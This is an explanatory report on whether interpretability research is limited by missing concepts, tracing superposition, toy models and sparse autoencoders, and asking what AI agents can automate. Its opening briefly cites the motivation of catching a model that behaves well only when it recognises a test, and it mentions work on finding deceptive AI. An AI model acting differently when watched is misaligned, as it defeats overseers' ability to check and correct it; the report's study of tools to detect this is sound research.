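# Does interpretability depend on conceptual breakthroughs that AI researchers will reach late?

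## The claim and the background it needs

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Part of this field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal causes of a network's behaviour, typically by changing something inside the network and observing how the output changes. Researchers hope that such explanations will expose faults that ordinary tests miss, for example in a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

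AI systems now do part of interpretability research, and many people expect them to do much more. Whether that will bring explanations of the most capable models in time depends on what the field lacks. AI can soon supply any missing labour, but if the field lacks ideas, AI's help may come late.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. A neuron is one unit of the network, and it outputs a single number for a given input. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. The weights determine how strongly one neuron affects another. An automatic training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs improve.

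For this reason, a trained network comes without an explanation of how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, worked from explicit rules and could show which ones it had applied. A language model has no list of rules to show. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

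The obvious place to start is the single neuron, and sometimes that works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation. They gave seven arguments for this reading. When they optimised an image to make such a neuron fire, they got curves. When they rotated an image that excited one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set weights by hand to build a curve detector, which behaved much like the original.

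The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If two neurons have five meanings each, the link between them combines 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

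Features offer a way round the problem. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Imagine a layer of only three neurons, whose outputs on some text are 2, 0.1 and 1. Suppose that the network represents "this text is in French" by the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results: 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. No single neuron stands for French here. The first and third neurons carry the feature jointly, and both may take part in other features too. In its strong form, this view treats all the activations h(x) on an input x as approximately a sum of features:

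h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

Each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature on the given input. Barez and colleagues consider the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced the curve detectors back to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The strong positive weights between the earlier and later detectors are arranged along a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier ones detect fragments along that curve.

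### Conceptual work and routine analysis

An explanation needs an ontology, meaning the kinds of thing it refers to, such as neurons or features. Conceptual work proposes a new ontology, hypothesis or question, as when researchers decide that the feature is the right unit. Routine analysis applies an existing method and ontology to more models, features or prompts, as when researchers label ten thousand features that a method has already extracted.

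Labelling already runs largely without people. In the standard procedure, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and guesses what the feature responds to, say "Python code that reads and writes files". A second model uses only that guess to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The correlation between predicted and real responses is the label's score, and if it is low, the feature is labelled again. Labelling ten thousand features this way takes computation and some auditing, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether features were the right thing to label.

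No comparable score exists for that question. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, illustrate the difference with biology: "Once you recognize cells, you can count them." They consider it an open question whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features at all. They argue that the first task in a young field is to find out which hypotheses are worth testing. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and careful measurement of the listed options would not have revealed the omission. They also report that summary statistics misled them in their own study of one variant of dictionary learning, a technique for extracting features. The statistics looked promising, and the team discovered the problem only when they inspected the features themselves.

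The forum post *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* makes the same point with a joke. An observer sees that a quantity rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it "must be polysemantic". A physicist would recognise the quantity as entropy, but the observer lacks that concept despite having the data.

The two kinds of work overlap. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, a cue for the edges of objects against a blurred background. Labelling these neurons took an idea that the researchers did not have when they started. They also credit their belief in understandable features to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, which suggests that labour can contribute to concepts as well as follow from them.

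### The argument in three premises

The view that interpretability will have to wait for its ideas rests on three premises:

1. The field's main advances so far came from new concepts and good judgement, and more labour would not have produced them.
2. AI will automate the execution of research before it automates the formation of concepts.
3. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, will need concepts that nobody yet has.

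If all of this is true, automated help arrives early for routine analysis and late for the work that matters most.

The historical premise supports the claim but doesn't prove it. A field that has needed a new concept at every step will probably need another, but its existing concepts may now be enough. Someone can therefore accept the whole history and still reject the conclusion, if they think features and circuits will be enough for frontier models once researchers develop them far enough. "Late" means later than the models that require the new concepts, so AI systems that learn to form those concepts in five years would be late only if such models arrive sooner.

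This report tests the claim about past advances against the histories of superposition, dictionary learning, large-scale feature extraction, borrowed scientific frameworks and attribution graphs. It tests the claim about the order of automation in the sections on the 2026 challenge to superposition, AI-run studies and research taste (judgement about which problems and explanations are worth pursuing). Two other sections discuss what frontier models need and estimate the delay.

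The claim that concepts are missing appears to have wide support inside the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", with several foundational problems unsolved. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* rejects the label but argues that the field has had two waves, each a small paradigm of its own, and that the second has entered a crisis. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, writes that the shortcomings of current features may require "rethinking the basis of computation in latent space", the space of a network's activations. As an alternative, he suggests querying and editing models in ordinary language. These researchers' judgements about their own subject show dissatisfaction with the present concepts, but they don't establish how hard the next ones will be to find.

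The evidence on what AI can automate is more mixed. Barez and colleagues recommend that humans set the criteria for a valid explanation and automated systems apply them. This fits the premise, but they recommend it as a safeguard against systematic error, not as a finding about what AI cannot do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that already design experiments and revise their own hypotheses, but warns that their apparent agreement with human explanations hides deeper problems of evaluation. In *Pando* (2026), a research agent worked for 25.5 hours with 22 human inputs. The paper reports that none of these inputs directed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs, although a suggestion to try radical approaches did help it progress after it had stalled. The agent also had an evaluation harness, a program for testing each attempt, which someone looking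 for a new ontology usually lacks.

### The rival view: scale, tools and search

The most serious objection is that concepts follow from scale, tools and search. If this is right, the field can invest in those and expect the ideas to come.

There is some good historical support for the view that an instrument can come before a concept. Olah and colleagues open with the microscope, which on their account let people see cells and so made cellular biology possible. Visualisations of neural networks may have played the same part for features.

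The case for scale draws on the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 thesis that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading, "scale is all you need", from a softer one, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* applies the lesson by proposing to train AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting behaviour from activations, and to improve them with more data and computation. People would then extract what the assistants had learned, without having to settle the ontology beforehand.

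*Prospects for Alignment Automation* develops the case for finding interpretability methods by search. One AI agent invents a method, and a second attempts a set of tasks with and without it. The first agent's reward grows as the method improves performance or reduces computation. That agent never sees the tasks used for scoring, so a trick that fits a single task earns little. The author expects that developing new paradigms will require AI systems that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and predicts with 66% confidence that these systems will arrive between 2027 and 2030, based on the measured growth in task length.

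The same post describes how search could succeed without producing concepts. If the optimisation works, it gives a 5% chance to a full decompilation of the network, 35% to new structures that generalise today's features and circuits, and 25% to a collection of task-specific tools that offers people no systematic insight. The post also concedes that the scoring rule may need a theoretical advance.

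Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a computer can tell a better explanation from a worse one before anybody has the right concept. If it can, automated search can improve explanations step by step. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on research agents, the speaker says his team believes automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is also automated to some extent. Barez and colleagues find that the field currently lacks widely accepted benchmarks. A large enough amount of AI labour might still make up for poor scoring. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a sceptical post about the field's prospects, makes no prediction about what thousands of years of expert AI labour in a data centre would achieve, and allows for unexpected breakthroughs.

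### Six questions for each case

Past advances can help to decide between these views if one puts the same questions to each of them.

1. What was the new idea? A famous paper may contain a new concept, a new name for an old one, or an old concept that finally worked. Olah and colleagues say of their own claims about features that others had suggested similar things before.
2. When did its ingredients become available? If the mathematics, models and computing power had lain ready for years, the idea was probably the scarce part. A short gap points to tools or scale.
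3. How much labour and compute did it take? An advance that a few people made on small models could not have gained much from a larger workforce. One that took thousands of hours might have.
4. Could anyone have scored success at the time? A reliable score would have let an automated search find the result, even if people in fact found it by insight.
5. How many groups reached it? Several independent discoveries within a short period suggest that the idea followed from the state of the field and did not depend on one person's rare judgement.
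6. Has it lasted? A concept that researchers later abandon may still have been useful, but it is weaker evidence that good judgement found the right path.

### What famous cases can prove

There are only a handful of cases, so reading one or two differently would change the overall picture. They are also all famous advances, and a list of those tends to overstate how much ideas contributed. People name new concepts and write their histories, but often don't do the same for the engineering that made them usable. The list also omits failed concepts, which makes conceptual work look more productive than it was.

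Olah and Jermyn defend one kind of cherry-picking, using Hooke's drawings of cells as an example. They argue that the drawings would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out, because structure so intricate could not be an accident of the lens. This is a sound argument that cells exist, but it doesn't show how often looking through a microscope leads to a discovery, and assessing the dispute about AI and concepts requires that kind of frequency. Olah is also an author of *Zoom In*, so some of the testimony about how the field finds its ideas comes from people who found them.

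Hindsight distorts the picture further. Once a concept works, its ingredients seem obviously to belong together, and the years before someone combined them look like a delay. Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839, which Olah and colleagues retell, contained three claims. Biologists kept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. A historian who knows the outcome can easily credit Schwann's judgement for the claims that survived, even though the same judgement produced the one about crystals.

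## Superposition: how a theory of mixed neurons was formed

Images optimised to excite the polysemantic cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property shared by all of them, so they rejected the idea that the neuron responds to something cats and cars have in common.

Olah and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, that neurons are mixed because the network detects different objects, such as cars and animals, with the same machinery and cannot separate them. They described a circuit in which the network separates cars from dogs before mixing them. One neuron in a fairly late layer detects cars cleanly by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

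They called this superposition and suggested that it happens because sharing neurons frees others for more important tasks. Sharing does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can then still determine which of the two is present.

Some researchers went further and doubted that neurons detect meaningful properties at all. They thought earlier reports of such neurons were mistaken. If they were right, a neuron with three meanings would need no special explanation.

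The car circuit is good evidence against the tangled machinery, but it is a single example, and it involves different neurons from the cat-and-car one. It also doesn't establish that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. (The 2026 challenge to superposition, which a later section covers, includes a new reading of the cat-and-car neuron itself.)

### Word senses as sums of directions

Much of the idea already existed in research on language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that a program learns from the company each word keeps. The word "tie" has one embedding but several meanings. They argued that its embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the embeddings that each meaning would have had on its own:

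v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, drawn match) + …

In their theory, each meaning's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words by merging pairs of ordinary ones throughout a text, then compared each merged word's learned embedding with the predicted sum. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs, and stayed above 0.7 when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

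The equation alone doesn't reveal the meanings, since one can write any vector as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore required each word's vector to be a sum of only a few directions from a set shared by all words. A standard sparse coding algorithm found about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, with at most five per word. The five for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers, the last of which they counted as an error.

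This is recognisably superposition, because there are more directions than dimensions and few are in use at a time. *xSense* (2018) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a decomposition, on word embeddings and linked the result to Arora's directions. But the coordinates of an embedding have no special status, so there were no puzzling individual neurons to explain. The explanation also relied on how ambiguous words occur in text, so it didn't account for why a network should overlap unrelated features.

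Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that Arora's work is the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. They add that Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding, and that researchers studying polysemantic neurons reached a similar hypothesis in parallel. The two lines of research were connected, since Goh also co-wrote *Zoom In*.

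### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features in a real network, so nobody can check directly whether they overlap. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They assumed that there are more features than neurons, that features differ in importance, and that most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. For example, few passages of text mention Martin Luther King.

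Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how strongly each direction is present in h, by the same multiply-and-add rule as in the earlier example of French text. The bias b then adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the total squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ:

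L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The first experiments used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network used one dimension for each of the five most important features and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, all the features overlapped. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

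### Five features in two dimensions

One case small enough to calculate by hand has five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that training arranges the features' directions as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If each direction is a vector of length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours.

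If feature 1 has the value 1 and every other feature is 0, the network should return 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

| Feature | WᵀWx | After a bias of −0.31 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference. Removing the positive interference requires the bias, which also lowers the correct answer to 0.69. Longer vectors can make up for that. If their length is about 1.20, all the overlaps grow by a factor of 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. But with such a large bias, a feature with value 0.5 would come back as only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues report that trained networks use a slight negative bias and adjust the lengths to compensate.

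The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active in the network in the table, each suppresses the other and the network outputs 0 for both. It also outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. Such combinations are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, only about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more.

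When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed suddenly from the pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions. The network dropped the rarer feature and used the pairs to represent the remaining four.

### Why the change is sudden

For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier theory by Saxe and colleagues to obtain a loss of roughly this form:

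L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second measures interference, and it squares each overlap, so it penalises positive and negative overlaps alike. Together, the two terms mean that storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. The ReLU changes this balance because a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

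Two features in a single dimension are enough to show the switch from dropping a feature to storing both. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. If the network keeps only one, its best output for the other is that feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If it stores them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1] with no bias, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.031 for dropping a feature and 0.003 for sharing the dimension. At p = 1, the errors are 0.083 and 0.333. They are equal at p = 4/7, and as p falls below that, the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

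Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, like water freezing. To map it, they trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and the results resembled the calculated map. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, leaving out the bias. He found that one of the transitions is gradual, and that the best solution can give both features the same direction when both are common and important.

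With many features, the geometry becomes more elaborate. For 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, so each feature receives 2/5 of a dimension. The measured values clustered at 2/5 and a few other fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern might be "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their toy model.

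These results don't yet concern polysemantic neurons, because one can rotate h in these networks without changing the output, so no coordinate of h is special. Elhage and colleagues then put a ReLU in the hidden layer, which gives the network real neurons, and trained it to compute absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could serve 20 features exactly, but they gave the network 100 features. When the features were common, every neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared, a few at first, and eventually all the neurons were polysemantic. The networks in between had both kinds, much as InceptionV1 does.

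### From toy networks to real ones

These experiments proved that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions and compute with them, but not that large models do so. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They were optimistic mainly because the toy networks reproduced what people had observed about polysemantic neurons. They expected superposition itself to carry over but were much less sure about the geometry.

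The toy models differ from language models in more than size. The experimenters supplied the features, and the input x stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The experiments therefore show what training does if there are many sparse features to represent, but no toy model of this kind can establish whether a language model's activations come from such features.

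Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network could represent a small number of features as directions at right angles to one another, each spread over all its neurons. Every neuron would then be mixed, although no two features interfered with each other. In another comment, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer describe a way of training toy models so that each neuron has a single meaning, which in some cases may not reduce performance. A shortage of neurons is therefore a possible cause of mixing, and researchers would have to show it separately for each real network.

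The assumption that features are directions passed a test it could have failed. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the colour of each square from its activations with a small nonlinear network, but not with a linear method, which seemed to count against the assumption. Chris Olah argued that the network might be using different features. Neel Nanda, who reached the same view independently, found that a linear method worked once he labelled the squares as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. This supports the assumption in one model trained on a game, but it is little evidence about whether features overlap. It is also a clear example of conceptual work, because changing the labels was enough to make an existing method work.

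### What was new and what it cost

Elhage and colleagues say that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". They contributed a setting in which they knew the correct features and could watch superposition appear, along with an account of when it helps a model. They were asking under what conditions training makes known features overlap, a question earlier researchers had not pursued in this form.

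The toy models drew on older ideas. Sparse coding dates from the 1990s, Arora's directions from 2016, and the interpretation of the car circuit from March 2020, two and a half years before the toy models. The network with 20 features and five dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, so a lack of computing power can't explain the delay. But the motive for the work came late. InceptionV1 has many clean neurons, and people could make progress by studying those. Clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models, which made the mixed ones much harder to set aside. Some of the delay may therefore reflect a lack of need rather than a lack of insight.

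The project also took a modest amount of labour. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olah suggested the toy model and Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments. The paper has 16 authors, and much of its theory came out of conversations among them. For one set of diagrams, they trained 1,000 networks for each one shown and kept the best, which is tedious but easy to automate. This doesn't count the thousands of hours that Olah and colleagues had already spent on individual neurons, without which there might have been no puzzle to model.

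Anyone could easily score success in the toy models by comparing the network's directions with the known features, but no score could establish whether the result mattered for InceptionV1 or a language model.

The superposition hypothesis has at least two partly separate origins, in word embeddings and in the study of neurons, while the demonstration has one. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the demonstration from an early draft, without the original code, and the two at OpenAI reported "very little fuss". This is strong evidence that carrying out the experiments was not the obstacle, but it is no evidence that these groups would have thought of the experiments themselves, because they had read the description first.

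Superposition has shaped much of the field's research, starting with dictionary learning, which tries to recover the overlapping features. Researchers still disagree about whether it correctly describes real networks.

### Could a blind search have found it?

If the experiments needed so little compute, an automated agent that trained thousands of small networks might have found superposition without any theory. Some of the paper's history supports this. Elhage plotted the number of dimensions per feature against sparsity, which a program could also have done, and noticed that the curve stayed flat at 1/2 for no apparent reason. Olah then defined the fraction of a dimension for a single feature, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer used it to investigate the shapes. Jared Kaplan and Martin Wattenberg also noticed independently that two features in one dimension was the simplest case worth studying,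 which suggests that some of the next steps were natural once the question had been posed.

The search would have had to include sparse inputs, a ReLU and fewer dimensions than features. These are all ordinary choices, so a broad sweep would probably have covered them. What the agent recorded matters more, because agents that tune networks usually watch the loss, which would have been uninformative here. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues warn that losses at different levels of superposition are not comparable. To detect superposition, the agent would have had to count the represented features or measure their overlaps, and anyone who programmed it to do so would already have given it part of the question.

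Even with the right plot, the finding could have looked unremarkable, because compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, had long shown that one can often recover a list of mostly zeros from a much shorter list. A small network that does this imperfectly is of minor interest unless someone connects it with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

The objection therefore holds for the phenomenon but is much weaker for the theory. More training runs would not have connected the unexplained observation to the relevant mathematics, which supports the view that progress here was limited by ideas. But that mathematics already existed, and an AI system that had read both literatures might have made the connection if someone had asked why neurons mix their meanings. No AI system in 2022 was capable of trying, so this case cannot show how hard the step would be for a machine.

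## Sparse dictionary learning: a borrowed method found several times at once

If a real network stores its features as overlapping directions, as the toy models did, researchers have to find those directions from its activations, without a list of the true features. Elhage and colleagues suggested three strategies, including dictionary learning, which expresses each data vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned set. Within 13 months, three teams had tried almost the same version of it on language models.

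If the three teams got the idea from one another rather than independently, their matching results are little stronger evidence than one result would be.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

All three teams used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes a vector x of another network's activations and tries to reproduce it:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns the activations into a list f of feature strengths, usually longer than x. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d. Each column is one direction in the space of activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts both tables of weights and both biases to reduce this loss:

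L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error measures how badly the SAE reproduces the activations, and the other term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength. The columns of W_d are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

This penalty sets weak entries to exactly zero. Suppose an entry's best strength without the penalty is a. With the penalty, the loss at strength f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. A penalty on the square of f would instead give a/(1 + λ), which shrinks every entry but sets none to zero. The penalty on f also makes the surviving entries too low, by λ/2 each in this simple case.

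The sparsity penalty also determines which of several perfect reconstructions the SAE should use. For example, if three features in two dimensions have directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (1.2, 1.6) equal both 2d₃ and 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second, so the loss is lower when the SAE uses d₃ alone.

The encoder has to find that answer in one step of arithmetic. The following encoder, built by hand, manages it when one feature is present with strength 2:

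f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 4⁄3 x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 8)

| Activations | Made from | Before the ReLU | Feature strengths f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2d₁ | 2, −2.67, −2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2d₂ | −1.5, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2d₃ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

The encoder fails on a weaker signal. If the third feature has strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder returns zero for every feature. Older algorithms avoid such mistakes by searching for the best combination of features separately for each input, which takes much more computation.

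### From the visual cortex to language models

The objective comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges in a particular orientation. They had a program learn a dictionary from which it could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using as few entries as possible for each patch. The entries it learned looked like small oriented edges. A year later they extended the method to dictionaries with more entries than the data has dimensions, the case that superposition requires.

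Signal processing supplied much of the theory. In the mid-2000s, David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed compressed sensing. They showed that choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values often recovers a sparse list exactly. If the measurements are random, the number needed to recover a list of n entries, k of them non-zero, grows roughly as k log(n/k). Dictionary learning must also find the dictionary, which compressed sensing assumes is known. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between finding the strengths for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary one column at a time.

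Barez and colleagues trace SAEs directly to this work. By 2011, Andrew Ng's lecture notes at Stanford already included the sparse autoencoder, with a slightly different penalty.

Language researchers adopted these methods for word embeddings. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues turned embeddings into longer, sparse vectors whose entries people found easier to interpret, and Arora's work on word senses followed a year later. In 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the internal activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Olshausen, an inventor of sparse coding, was one of the paper's four authors.

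They learned one dictionary for all the layers. One entry represented "left" in the sense of departing. In the lowest layer it also responded to the left hand and the left wing of a party, but by layer 4 it responded only to the verb. Its strength in that layer was enough to distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

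Other entries represented patterns nobody had thought to look for, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. That pattern appeared in none of the 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6, but in 64.5% of those in layer 8 and 95.5% of those in layer 10. Training the dictionary took about two days on one gaming graphics card.

### Three teams in 13 months

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They began with artificial activations that contained twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they measured the cosine similarity to the nearest learned direction, then averaged the results.

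To their slight surprise, a plain SAE recovered the true features almost completely over nearly a tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to about eight times larger than necessary. They had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, and this did happen when the penalty was too low.

For a real network they needed other signs of success, so they counted dictionary entries that never became active, looked for ranges of the penalty over which the loss stayed flat, and compared dictionaries of different sizes. All three methods worked on the artificial data. On a six-layer language model the results looked too different to support a firm conclusion. Sharkey later called these results "underwhelming" and suspected that the SAEs had needed more training. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the problem in January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse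 coding update*. The June 2023 forum post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* describes their update as promising for extremely small models.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published clearer results on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They studied two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A typical training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

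The team judged the features by their scores from automatic labelling. In the early layers, the features scored far better than directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two older techniques for decomposing data. The advantage over independent component analysis had disappeared by layer 4 of the smaller model, and any advantage was minimal in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary, which the team listed without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

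Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the larger model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied selected feature strengths from that run into the original one. They needed fewer changes to move the model's output towards that of the second version than they did with principal components. This is better evidence than labels alone, because the SAE was trained on activations without any information about this task.

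The dictionaries still lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examined a smaller language model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, in much greater detail. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

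One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matched the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The team chose this feature partly because it was easy to check, so it doesn't show how closely a typical feature matches a single concept.

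For a broader comparison, they trained a second model from a different random starting point and matched its features to those of the first. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So the features were not accidents of one training run, although both models had learned from the same text.

Later work has weakened some of this evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that common measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. This objection applies less to the tests in which researchers changed a feature and observed the output than to the labelling scores.

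### How independent the teams were

The three teams had a good deal of contact.

| Date | Work | Known contact |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Trenton Bricken, later first author of the Anthropic paper, commented on the work, which cites a 2022 paper of his on a related autoencoder |
| June 2023 | *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* | Sharkey answered questions; the post mentions another replication by Bricken at Anthropic |
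| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Sharkey supervised the project and was an author; Adam Jermyn of Anthropic commented on a draft |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Four of Cunningham's team of five commented on the paper |

Cunningham's project clearly continued Conjecture's. Besides having Sharkey as supervisor, the team named the interim report as its motivation.

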